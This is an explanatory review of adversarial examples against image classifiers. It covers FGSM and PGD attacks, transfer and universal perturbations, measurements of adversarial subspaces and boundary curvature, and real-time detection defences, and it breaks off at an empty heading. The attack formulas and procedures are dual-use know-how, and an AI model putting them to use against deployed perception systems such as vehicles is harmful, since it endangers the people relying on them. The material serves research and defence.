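# Adversarial subspaces of deep neural networks and real-time defences against adversarial inputs

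## What is an adversarial subspace, and what is a just-in-time defence?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian". Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps whose numerical settings (the parameters) come from training on labelled pictures. Such a network can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still mislabel one that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice. An input changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong is called an adversarial example. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the effect in deep networks, and it persists. The introduction to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates it with a picture of a panda and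 a near-identical copy that gets a different label.

The inputs near a picture that a network misclassifies form connected regions, rather than isolated points, and extend in many independent directions. Researchers call these regions adversarial subspaces. The camera on a car or drone delivers a new frame every few tens of milliseconds, and recognising a manipulated frame is of little use once the vehicle has acted on it. A just-in-time defence is a safeguard that acts before the vehicle responds to the manipulated frame.

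### Scores, loss and the size of a change

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel in greyscale or three per pixel in colour. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 numbers, and one in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072. Each picture x is therefore a point in a space of 784 or 3,072 dimensions. The network computes one score per class, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and chooses the class with the highest score. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the decision boundary between two classes i and j as the set of points where their scores tie, fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x). An attacker fools the classifier by pushing x across such a boundary.

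A network with parameters θ is trained using a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network gives the correct label y for a picture x a low probability. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of that probability. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss on fixed pictures, while an attacker keeps θ fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss. The attacker's main tool is the input gradient, ∇ₓJ, which has one entry per pixel and gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, which already computes gradients during training, computes it quickly.

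Whether a change counts as slight depends on how it is measured. If δ is the change to a picture x, the altered picture is x + δ. The l2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, which is ordinary straight-line length. The l-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. An l-infinity budget of 0.01 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.01, and over 10,000 pixels such a change can have an l2 norm of 1. Neither norm measures what people notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used l-infinity and left better measures of perceptual similarity to later research.

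Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel by its own weight, adds up the results to get a score, w·x, and labels the image "stop sign" if the score is above zero. The image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01, which is two or three brightness levels out of the 256 in a normal image file. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 1. An image that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2 and is no longer labelled a stop sign. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change at random, most of the effects would have cancelled and the score would typically have moved by about 0.01, a hundred times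 less.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) puts this argument in general form. For n weights of average size m, an l-infinity change of ε can shift the score by εmn, which MIT CSAIL's *lecture 11* writes as ε‖w‖₁. This shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the largest change per pixel stays the same.

### Attacks, and training against them

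A deep network is not a linear score, but over a short distance it may behave like one. On that assumption Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights in the calculation with the input gradient and obtained the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

FGSM changes every pixel by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. It needs only one gradient per image, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had used a computationally intensive optimisation on each image to find the smallest change that produced a chosen wrong label. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM made a standard network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

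Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the same kind of step many times. It usually starts from a random point inside the budget, takes a small step of size α, recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Π is the projection that pulls the picture back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. For the linear score above, repeating the step doesn't help, because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes direction as the picture changes, so recalculating it at each step makes the attack stronger. On a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened against attack, accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, with a budget of 8 brightness levels for both attacks. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the runs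 ended at very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they could not exclude rare points with higher loss that gradients don't lead to.

FGSM and PGD both assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and parameters. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attacker as one who can only observe the model's outputs. Such an attacker can still succeed because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model often fools another. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) describes how the attacker can train a substitute model, possibly on answers collected from the target, attack the substitute with full knowledge of it, and send the result to the target. Szegedy and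 colleagues had already measured transfer on MNIST. A smaller network misclassified 20.3% of the digits altered to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, but made no errors on digits altered with random noise of greater average size. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than direct ones, but they can still work against a defence that only hides the model's parameters.

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, such as a sticker or a printed sheet, confined to a small area of the scene. It is easier to produce in the physical world than a precise change to every pixel of a camera image. The attacker can use any colours within the patch, so its natural limit is its area rather than an l2 or l-infinity budget. Measurements of the distance from an image to the decision boundary therefore do not necessarily apply to patches.

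The best-known countermeasure is adversarial training, which puts adversarial examples, with their correct labels, into the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and FGSM-altered digits equal weight in the loss, making fresh altered digits as the network changed. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues stated the aim as a problem with two nested parts:

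minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which they approximated with PGD, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack returns. If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss small enough everywhere, no allowed change could fool the network. In practice the maximum is approximate, and the protection covers only the kind and size of change in the formula. Protection also depends on the strength of the attack used in training, and networks trained on large FGSM changes learned to handle FGSM but stayed defenceless against PGD. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3%, compared with 95.2% under normal training. Those figures are from 2017, but Paiton and colleagues still describe the method as widely considered the state of the art. Their own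 measurements show that it moves the decision boundary away from the images and makes it flatter.

### From scattered pockets to connected regions

Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example close to every picture they tried, in every network they studied, but random changes seemed almost never to produce such a close one. Noise strong enough to make MNIST digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, whereas deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The researchers concluded that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" and compared them to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line, although a number drawn at random is almost never rational.

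The analogy describes the puzzle well but explains little. In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin objected that although one can write down a classifier that fails on exactly the rational numbers, it is unclear why training would produce anything so strange.

Goodfellow and colleagues had by then tested whether adversarial examples lie in small, scattered pockets. They took a digit, fixed the FGSM direction and varied ε continuously. The wrong labels held over long, unbroken stretches, whereas pockets should have made the label flicker between right and wrong. Their linear argument predicts this result. It also predicts that a large enough step along any of a broad set of directions should produce an adversarial example, because any direction with a positive dot product with the loss gradient raises the loss. When a deep network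 and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they agreed on the wrong answer 84.6% of the time, which is hard to explain if each network has its own tiny pockets at precise locations. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) credits this work and a 2016 chapter by Warde-Farley and Goodfellow with replacing the idea of scattered pockets with that of a contiguous space of several dimensions.

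The evidence supports the geometry of adversarial subspaces better than it supports the linear explanation for them. A network built from the most common components is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into many regions and follows a different linear rule in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a picture and its FGSM copy lie in different regions, and that the rule changes more often along the FGSM direction than along a random one. If near-linearity were the full explanation, the two pictures should lie in the same region. Connected adversarial regions do not depend on that explanation. Paiton and colleagues searched for the decision boundary directly, without assuming that the network is linear, and found it close to the original picture throughout large, continuous subspaces. They regard this as evidence against isolated pockets,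 and it is the most direct evidence so far.

Mądry and colleagues found that some of the changes PGD produced pointed partly against the gradient at the original picture, and that the strongest ones lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another. The loss dipped between two of them but stayed well above its value at a random point. A set of directions taken from one gradient will therefore miss some of the ways to fool a network.

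### Three meanings of "adversarial subspace"

The phrase now covers three different objects, and a finding about one of them need not hold for the others.

An adversarial subspace is the set of all combinations of a group of adversarial directions around a single input. A small step in an adversarial direction changes the model's answer. Tramèr and colleagues look for as many of these directions as possible, all at right angles to one another, in which a step within the allowed size raises the loss enough to cause an error. The right angles prevent slight variations of one direction from being counted as separate directions. The number of directions is the subspace's dimension, which can run to dozens for digit images. Paiton and colleagues instead search for the shortest step across the model's decision boundary, then for the shortest such step at right angles to the first, and so on.

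Ma and colleagues use "adversarial subspace" differently, to mean the connected region around an adversarial example in which all points mislead the classifier in a similar way. This is a set of points rather than directions, and it need not lie in pixel space. Inputs can also be compared by their activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer of a network produces. Two pictures that are close in pixels may be far apart in the activations of a late layer, which is why detection methods often rely on activations. In work on detection, "adversarial subspace" usually refers to such a region.

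The remaining meaning is a fixed subspace that works for many inputs. The attacker chooses a small set of directions once and builds every attack from combinations of them. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) examines when such a subspace is "adversarially viable". The motivation was that black-box attacks often succeed after surprisingly few queries, which in effect confines the attacker to far fewer dimensions than the image has. A subspace at right angles to the gradient is useless, at least where the network is close to linear, because moving within it brings the image no nearer to the boundary. A good subspace contains a useful part of the gradient for most images. The extreme case is a universal attack, a single pattern that confuses the model on most inputs.

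The linear score from the earlier calculation shows how the three relate. Its gradient is the same at every picture, so one direction fools it everywhere and a one-dimensional shared subspace is enough. In a deep network the gradient varies from picture to picture, so finding many directions that fool it at one picture does not guarantee that any of them will work on another.

In all three senses, the "subspace" contains points that are not adversarial. A linear subspace contains the zero vector and all multiples of each of its vectors, including negative ones. Here the zero vector is the original picture, which the model classifies correctly, and reversing a successful change generally moves the picture away from the boundary it had crossed. Suppose the linear score starts at 0.4, and altering only the first 5,000 pixels lowers it by 0.5, as does altering only the other 5,000. These two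 changes are at right angles, and each fools the classifier. Adding them also fools it, but subtracting one from the other leaves the score at 0.4. The misclassified points therefore fill only part of the plane that the two directions span. In a deep network, that part has curved edges. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes boundaries that are flat in some directions and strongly curved in others. "Region" is nearly always a better word than "subspace" for the misclassified points, though "subspace" is a convenient name for the directions.

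### Detectors and just-in-time defences

If adversarial inputs lie in regions with a distinctive geometry, a second program might recognise them. Such a program, called a detector, flags an input as adversarial without correcting the model's answer. Most detectors compute a suspicion score and flag the input when the score passes a threshold. Ma and colleagues, for instance, base their score on local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how fast the number of neighbours of a point grows with distance from it.

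Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. The choice of harmless inputs affects both the training and the result. Ma and colleagues included images with random noise of the same size as the attack, because a detector that only recognises noise would also flag grainy photographs.

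Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Plotting the first against the second over all thresholds gives a curve, and the area under it is called the AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Researchers like the AUC because it does not depend on a choice of threshold. But a detector in use has to run at one threshold, and the AUC can be a misleading guide to how well it works there. For example, a detector that catches nothing until its false positive rate reaches 5%, and everything from that point on, has an AUC of 0.95 but is useless to anyone who can tolerate a false positive rate of only 1%.

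A just-in-time defence acts on the input now being processed, early enough for its result to affect the decision based on that input. At 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives about every 33 milliseconds, and the classifier needs part of that interval. The defence's worst-case latency, the longest time it can take on the target hardware, must meet the deadline. Average latency is not enough because an attacker may be able to choose inputs that take longer to process. Detecting an adversarial input must also lead to a response, such as a corrected label or a more cautious manoeuvre. A tool that analyses recordings after a drive may be a good detector, but it is not a just-in-time defence. Neither is adversarial training, which happens entirely before the network goes into use, although it combines well with just-in-time defences.

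In published work, "just-in-time" mostly describes the attacker. *ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) uses it for attacks generated on the fly. For example, an attacker might hear the start of a command to a voice assistant, predict the rest and play a disturbance that turns it into a different command. The paper distinguishes the time an attacker has before the input arrives from the time left afterwards. A defender can divide the work in the same way. Training a detector and collecting reference examples can take weeks beforehand, and only the work that requires the input counts against the deadline.

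## In how many directions around one input does a classifier fail?

A CIFAR-10 image can change in 3,072 independent directions and an MNIST digit in 784. Two research groups have counted the independent directions in which a small step causes an error. Tramèr and colleagues computed candidate directions from the gradient at the image and then tested them on the network. Paiton and colleagues searched for the decision boundary directly. The two groups counted different things, but both found dozens of directions around many images.

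### Counting directions from the gradient

Tramèr and colleagues call their method the gradient-aligned adversarial subspace, or GAAS. It starts from a picture x, a maximum l2 length ε for each step, and the rise in loss γ needed to cause an error. A short step r raises the loss by about r·g, where g is the input gradient ∇ₓJ. The goal is to find as many mutually perpendicular steps as possible, each no longer than ε, that satisfy r·g ≥ γ.

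A step straight along the gradient raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂, the most that any step of that length can achieve. If this is more than the attacker needs, the step can point partly away from the gradient and still succeed, which leaves room for other steps at right angles to it. A short lemma gives the exact amount of room. Let u be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let α be a number between 0 and 1. In a space of d dimensions, the largest number of orthogonal unit vectors that can each have an inner product of at least α with u is

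k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

To prove it, suppose that v₁, …, vₖ are such vectors. The inner product u·vᵢ is the length of the projection of u onto the direction vᵢ. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared lengths of the projections onto perpendicular directions add up to at most the squared length of u, which is 1. Each square is at least α², so kα² ≤ 1 and k ≤ 1/α². Also, k cannot exceed d, because a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions.

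A set of k vectors can reach this limit. Given k perpendicular unit vectors, the unit vector that leans equally towards all of them has an inner product of 1/√k with each, which is at least α. Rotating the whole arrangement until this vector coincides with u preserves lengths and angles, so the k rotated perpendicular vectors are the ones required.

Each of the attacker's steps is one of these unit vectors stretched to length ε. The condition r·g ≥ γ then becomes v·u ≥ γ/(ε‖g‖₂), so α = γ/(ε‖g‖₂). Unless the result exceeds d,

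k ≈ (ε‖g‖₂/γ)²

If a full step along the gradient would raise the loss by five times the necessary amount, α is 1/5 and there are 25 directions, each about 78 degrees from the gradient. Doubling the budget quadruples the number of directions.

The preprint inverts this substitution, giving α = ε‖g‖₂/γ, and its explanation has the same error, with the number of directions growing with γ and shrinking as the budget grows. That cannot be right, because a larger budget never removes a direction the attacker already had. The lemma itself is correct. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) gives the correct relation, in which k orthogonal steps of length ε can each raise the linearised loss by ε‖g‖₂/√k.

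If the loss is linear, the boundary lies at a distance D = γ/‖g‖₂ along the gradient, and the formula becomes k ≈ (ε/D)². The count then depends only on the ratio of the budget ε to D. A high GAAS count therefore doesn't imply an unusual boundary, since even a linear classifier with one flat boundary has 25 orthogonal adversarial directions when the budget is five times the distance to the boundary.

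### The counts on real networks

Nobody knows the right γ in advance, so Tramèr and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that produced the most misclassified pictures. On MNIST they allowed steps with an l2 norm of up to 5, which would change every pixel by about 18% of the brightness range if spread evenly over the picture. They computed the steps on a source network and tested them on both that network and a second one, the target. They did this for a pair of fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, and for a pair of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the picture.

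| MNIST result | Fully connected pair | Convolutional pair |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal directions that fool the source, on average | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Directions that also fool the target, on average | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random points in the span that fool the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random points in the span that fool the target | 89% | 63% |

The classifier failed in more than 200 directions around the most vulnerable digits. The abstract's estimate of about 25 dimensions refers to the directions that transfer between the two fully connected networks. About two directions transfer between the two convolutional networks, which are the more common design for images.

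The fooling rates for random points depend on how one draws the points. Suppose the loss is linear and the set of directions is as large as the lemma allows. Then a mixture of the directions with nonnegative weights, scaled to the full budget, always fools the source network. If the weights can have either sign, about one mixture in six does. A rate of 99% therefore suggests either nonnegative weights or a loss that is far from linear. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* proposes calling the set of adversarial steps a "cone" rather than a "subspace", and notes that its dimension changes with the budget.

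Tramèr and colleagues also tried searches that find one direction at a time, which did much worse. One added the second derivatives of the loss to the linear approximation. Its first step lay almost exactly along the gradient, and the best step at right angles to the first did not fool the network, so the count was 1.00. Another search stayed inside the region around the digit where the network is linear. It found 2.58 directions on average, of which 0.45 transferred. GAAS does better because it divides the gradient evenly among its steps.

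Classifiers of data other than images also fail in many directions. The team tested this on DREBIN, a collection of Android programs that includes malware, describing each program by 1,000 yes-or-no features. By flipping at most ten features at a time, they found an average of 42 non-overlapping sets of changes per program that fooled the network, and 22 of these also fooled a second network. Flipping ten features at random caused no extra errors. The team did not verify that the altered malware would still work.

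A more serious problem is that the steps GAAS tests may not be perpendicular. Some steps push pixels below 0 or above 1, and GAAS clips these pixels back into range before passing the picture to the network. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST digits and measured the angles after clipping, no pair of steps was exactly perpendicular. They concluded that the published dimensions are based on ill-defined subspaces. MNIST is especially prone to this problem because over 80% of the pixels in an average digit are already fully black or fully white, so clipping undoes any change that pushes them out of range.

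Vectors that are no longer at right angles can still be independent, so clipping doesn't prove that the true number of dimensions is lower. But the lemma no longer limits the count, because without right angles one could list any number of slight variations on the gradient, so the figures of 44 and 25 are best treated as rough estimates.

The count can also be wrong when the gradient is unreliable. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* extended GAAS to l-infinity budgets and applied it to 500 ImageNet photographs, stopping at 100 directions per photograph. A normally trained network had more than 50 adversarial directions around 30% of the photographs. At budgets of 10 or more brightness levels, a network trained on single-step attacks had no gradient-aligned adversarial directions for about 80% of the photographs, and at least 90 for most of the others.

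Most of the zeros do not indicate safety. Training had made the loss bend sharply near each photograph, so the gradient there pointed the wrong way. A single-step attack with a budget of 16 levels caused errors on 26.6% of photographs, but errors rose to 64.8% when the attacker took a small random step before computing the gradient. A GAAS count of zero may therefore mean only that the gradient at the photograph is uninformative.

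### How close two models' boundaries lie

Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know why directions that cause errors in one model also cause them in another, so they measured where different models' boundaries lie. They moved from each test picture along a straight line in steps of 0.05 until the model's answer changed. They repeated this for three lines, which led towards the nearest test picture of another class, an adversarial example, and a random input that the model puts in another class. They then compared the distance to one model's boundary with the gap between that boundary and another model's along the same line.

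The distance to the boundary was shortest along the adversarial line and longest along the random line, which fits the finding that noise rarely causes errors. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the picture to the first boundary. Between two fully connected MNIST networks, the average distance along the adversarial line was 1.64 and the average gap was 0.32. An attacker who can move the picture by 5 can go well past both boundaries. When the target was adversarially trained, the gap widened to 0.63, but a step of about 2.3 was still enough to cross both boundaries on average.

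Adversarial training had thus hardly moved this network's decision boundary, although it made direct attacks harder by leaving the gradient less useful for finding adversarial inputs. This result applies to the early form of adversarial training, and Paiton and colleagues found a much larger shift in networks trained with newer techniques.

The distances explain transfer between these models better than transfer in general. The team compared fully connected networks with two simpler kinds of classifier, logistic regression and support vector machines, and the gaps were much larger when the adversarial line came from a support vector machine. They did not measure these distances for convolutional networks, where only 2.24 of 15.18 directions transferred.

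They also asked whether transfer is inevitable. For classifiers that tell 3s from 7s, they shifted each digit by a length of 4 towards the other class, along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. They did not use a model to choose this shift. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. Some transfer therefore comes from the data, because accurate models of very different kinds all respond to the difference between the class averages.

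A small change to the digits stopped attacks from transferring between a linear and a quadratic classifier. On the unaltered digits, more than 60% of attacks had transferred. The team altered two central pixels so that their values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear classifier cannot use this clue, but a quadratic one, which can multiply pixels together, relies on it. Attacks on the linear classifier then did not fool the quadratic one, and flipping the sign of the two pixels fooled only the quadratic one. Two accurate models can therefore both be fragile without sharing their weaknesses, at least on data built for the purpose.

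### Searching for the boundary itself

For a picture x, Paiton and colleagues look for the shortest change δ that produces an error, by solving

minimise 1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖

where L is the cross-entropy loss for the correct class and κ sets how heavily length counts. The solution must satisfy three conditions: some wrong class outscores the correct one, every pixel stays between 0 and 1, and δ is perpendicular to all the changes found earlier. They then repeat the search, with each new change added to those already found. Because the pixel limits are part of the search, no clipping follows and the right angles survive.

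The search is greedy, so each step takes the best available direction without regard to later steps. The shortest route to a flat boundary is the perpendicular, and every direction at right angles to it runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. A linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine flat boundaries around the correct class, so, ignoring complications from the pixel limits, an exact greedy search would stop after at most nine directions. Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every one of their 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, and stopped there only to save computing time. Several of those directions must lead to the same wrong class, which a single flat boundary would not allow. The result is therefore more informative about the boundary than 50 directions from GAAS would be.

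The 100 pictures included ten from each class, and all the networks classified them correctly. The team tested two designs, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each with normal and with adversarial training. The accuracies below are for attacks that move along only the first direction or only the tenth.

| l2 budget | Normal training, 1st direction | Normal training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
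|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

A budget of 0.25, spread evenly, changes each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 picture by about one brightness level out of 256. That is enough to fool a normally trained network on most pictures, even along the tenth direction. The distance to the boundary grows with each new direction, fastest over the first few. The changes remain hard to see even beyond the fiftieth direction.

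Adversarial training pushes the boundary several times further from the input. It also reduces the number of adversarial directions, because the changes become visible from about the twentieth direction onwards. Some changes begin to resemble the wrong class. For example, ships that the network classifies as cars acquire wheel-like shapes. Training method affected the distances much more than architecture did. The two normally trained networks gave nearly the same distances, and among the adversarially trained networks, the WideResNet's boundary was somewhat further away than the ResNet's.

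An attacker also needs to know how far away the boundary lies between the 50 axes. In each subspace, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions, combining the axes with positive or negative weights, and located the boundary along each direction by bisection. The distances to the boundary were usually similar to those along the axes, and their spread grew smoothly as the team added dimensions. In a minority of cases, the boundary lay much further away between the axes than along any of them. These gaps were smaller after adversarial training. Random sampling had little effect on the measured distances. For one image, ten repeats gave a mean distance of 0.0933 with a standard deviation of 0.0007.

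Adversarial training also changed the wrong labels. After normal training, the 50 directions around a picture led to relatively few classes. In the ResNet, adversarial training spread them more evenly over the wrong classes for pictures from eight of the ten classes, all except birds and ships. In the WideResNet, it did so for only six.

### How curved the boundary is

If greedy search can find 50 directions, the boundary must bend. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) also found evidence of bending. It reports that 11% of the straight lines drawn between pairs of correctly classified ship pictures left the "ship" class on the way. That could not happen with flat boundaries, because the region that a linear classifier assigns to a class contains every straight line between two of its points. The paper also reports that stepping along the gradient often gives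 a good estimate of the distance to the boundary, so the gradient can be a fair guide to distance even when it is a poor guide to the boundary's shape.

Paiton and colleagues measure the bending with the shape operator, a matrix that describes how the perpendicular to a smooth surface turns as one moves along the surface in each direction. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. The size of each is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the surface in the corresponding direction, so a sphere of radius 2 has a curvature of 1/2 everywhere. The decision boundary of a CIFAR-10 network has 3,071 principal curvatures at every point, one fewer than the number of input dimensions.

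Near a boundary point, one can solve the equation fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x) for one coordinate and write it as a function h of all the others. The shape operator is then

S = −(I + ∇h∇hᵀ)⁻¹ H / √(1 + ‖∇h‖²)

where I is the identity matrix and H holds the second derivatives of h. On a flat boundary H is zero, and so is every curvature. To see how the boundary bends within a chosen subspace, the team restricts S to it by computing P S Pᵀ, where the rows of P are the subspace's axes.

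Second derivatives require a smooth network, and the usual networks are piecewise linear, so the team trained networks with smooth units, which hardly affected accuracy. They then measured 50 pictures, using ten directions for each. At every boundary point they found, the boundary curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. It curved more next to adversarial examples than midway between two ordinary test pictures, and much more within the subspaces the search found than within random ones. Adversarial training flattened the boundary in all these places, but least in the random subspaces.

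With normal training the average curvature was negative, which in the paper's convention means that the boundary curves away from the picture. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) had also reported mostly negative curvature. It found that different pictures share the few directions in which the boundary is strongly curved, a first hint that a fixed set of directions might cause errors on many inputs.

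Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier curvature formulas are wrong, because they give incorrect results for spheres, whose curvature is known. The criticism is fair for the formula Moosavi-Dezfooli published in 2019, which does not normalise the gradient and can be wrong by several orders of magnitude. It is less fair for the formula Poole and colleagues published in 2016. That formula's errors in the test equal 1/(nr) for a sphere of radius r in n dimensions, which is exactly the error expected if it returns all the correct curvatures plus one extra zero. An extra zero hardly matters in 3,072 dimensions, so although the new method passes the sphere test almost perfectly, its results do not invalidate everything measured with the 2016 formula.

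### How large is a "large" subspace?

The subspaces that Paiton and colleagues call large have up to 50 dimensions, many more than the one or two that earlier studies examined at a time, but only 1.6% of the 3,072 available. The search stopped at 50 for every CIFAR-10 picture, so the true number may be much higher. The data also don't show where the growth in distance would end.

The 50 dimensions are also far from typical. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) confined PGD to randomly chosen subspaces and measured how often it succeeded. Under an l2 budget of ε, success depended almost entirely on ε√(m/d), where m is the dimension of the subspace and d is the dimension of the input space. A linear model predicts this, because a random subspace captures on average about √(m/d) of the gradient's length.

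There are many adversarial directions, but an attacker has to search for them. In a random subspace of 50 dimensions out of 3,072, the factor is about 0.13, so the attacker would need a perturbation nearly eight times the usual size. In the subspaces that Paiton and colleagues found, the boundary is only modestly further away than at its nearest point.

The distances along the axes are upper bounds, because an optimiser can miss a closer part of the boundary and a greedy choice of 50 directions need not be the best set of 50. The boundary may therefore be even nearer than measured.

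The treatment of sampled directions has the opposite effect, because Paiton and colleagues left out every direction in which the boundary lay beyond the permitted pixel values. This left as little as 40% of the directions for the normally trained network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. A straight line that leaves the permitted range never re-enters it, so the search found no valid adversarial picture in any of the discarded directions. The reported distances therefore describe only the directions in which an attack is possible, which may be fewer than half for the normally trained network. "Large" fairly describes the number of axes, but much of the space between them may contain no adversarial pictures.

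The results on MNIST are weaker, although the researchers describe them as largely consistent. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits, and in six-dimensional subspaces of the normally trained network the boundary was out of range 90% of the time. With a budget of 2, accuracy was 1.8% along the first direction but 93.6% along the tenth. On CIFAR-10, a budget that nearly always caused an error along the first direction usually did so along the tenth as well. This difference may arise because the black and white pixels of MNIST leave little room for change. It suggests that the size of an adversarial subspace depends on the data as well as the network.

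Dimension can also describe a whole class rather than the area around one picture. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) considers all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat", including patterns that look like noise to a person. Across 18 networks, even the most robust had sets of far higher dimension than the set of pictures that people would call cats. This dimension does not count the directions in which a short step from one picture reaches the boundary. A network can have few such directions around a given photograph and still classify an enormous variety of meaningless inputs as cats.

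## Which subspaces fool a classifier on many inputs at once?

The dozens of adversarial directions around one picture are of little use on another unless the two pictures share some of them. If many pictures share a direction, an attacker can compute a change once and reuse it.

### One change for most images

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) studied classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They found changes that each alter the label a classifier gives to most images, and called them universal perturbations.

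Their algorithm starts with no change (v = 0) and goes through a set of training images one at a time. If adding v doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra step that moves the altered image across the decision boundary, adds this step to v, and projects v back within the size limit. It makes several passes through the set, until v changes a large enough share of the labels.

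The team computed v from 10,000 training images and tested it on 50,000 others. The l-infinity budget was 10 brightness levels out of 256. The table gives the share of test images whose label changed, including images the network had misclassified before v was added.

| Network used to compute v | Labels changed on the same network | Labels changed on the five other networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
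| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

The VGG-19 pattern changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five networks, so it would have been a good choice for an attacker who did not know which of the six was the target. These networks are a decade old, and the figures are weak evidence of how well the same algorithm would work on current ones.

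The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation limited to about 4% of an average image's l2 length changed 85% of the labels, while random vectors of the same length changed 10%. Finding a good direction takes few images. With 500 training images, fewer than one per class, the algorithm found a perturbation that changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on new images. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that changing half of the labels takes around 2,000 images.

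### What the boundaries have in common

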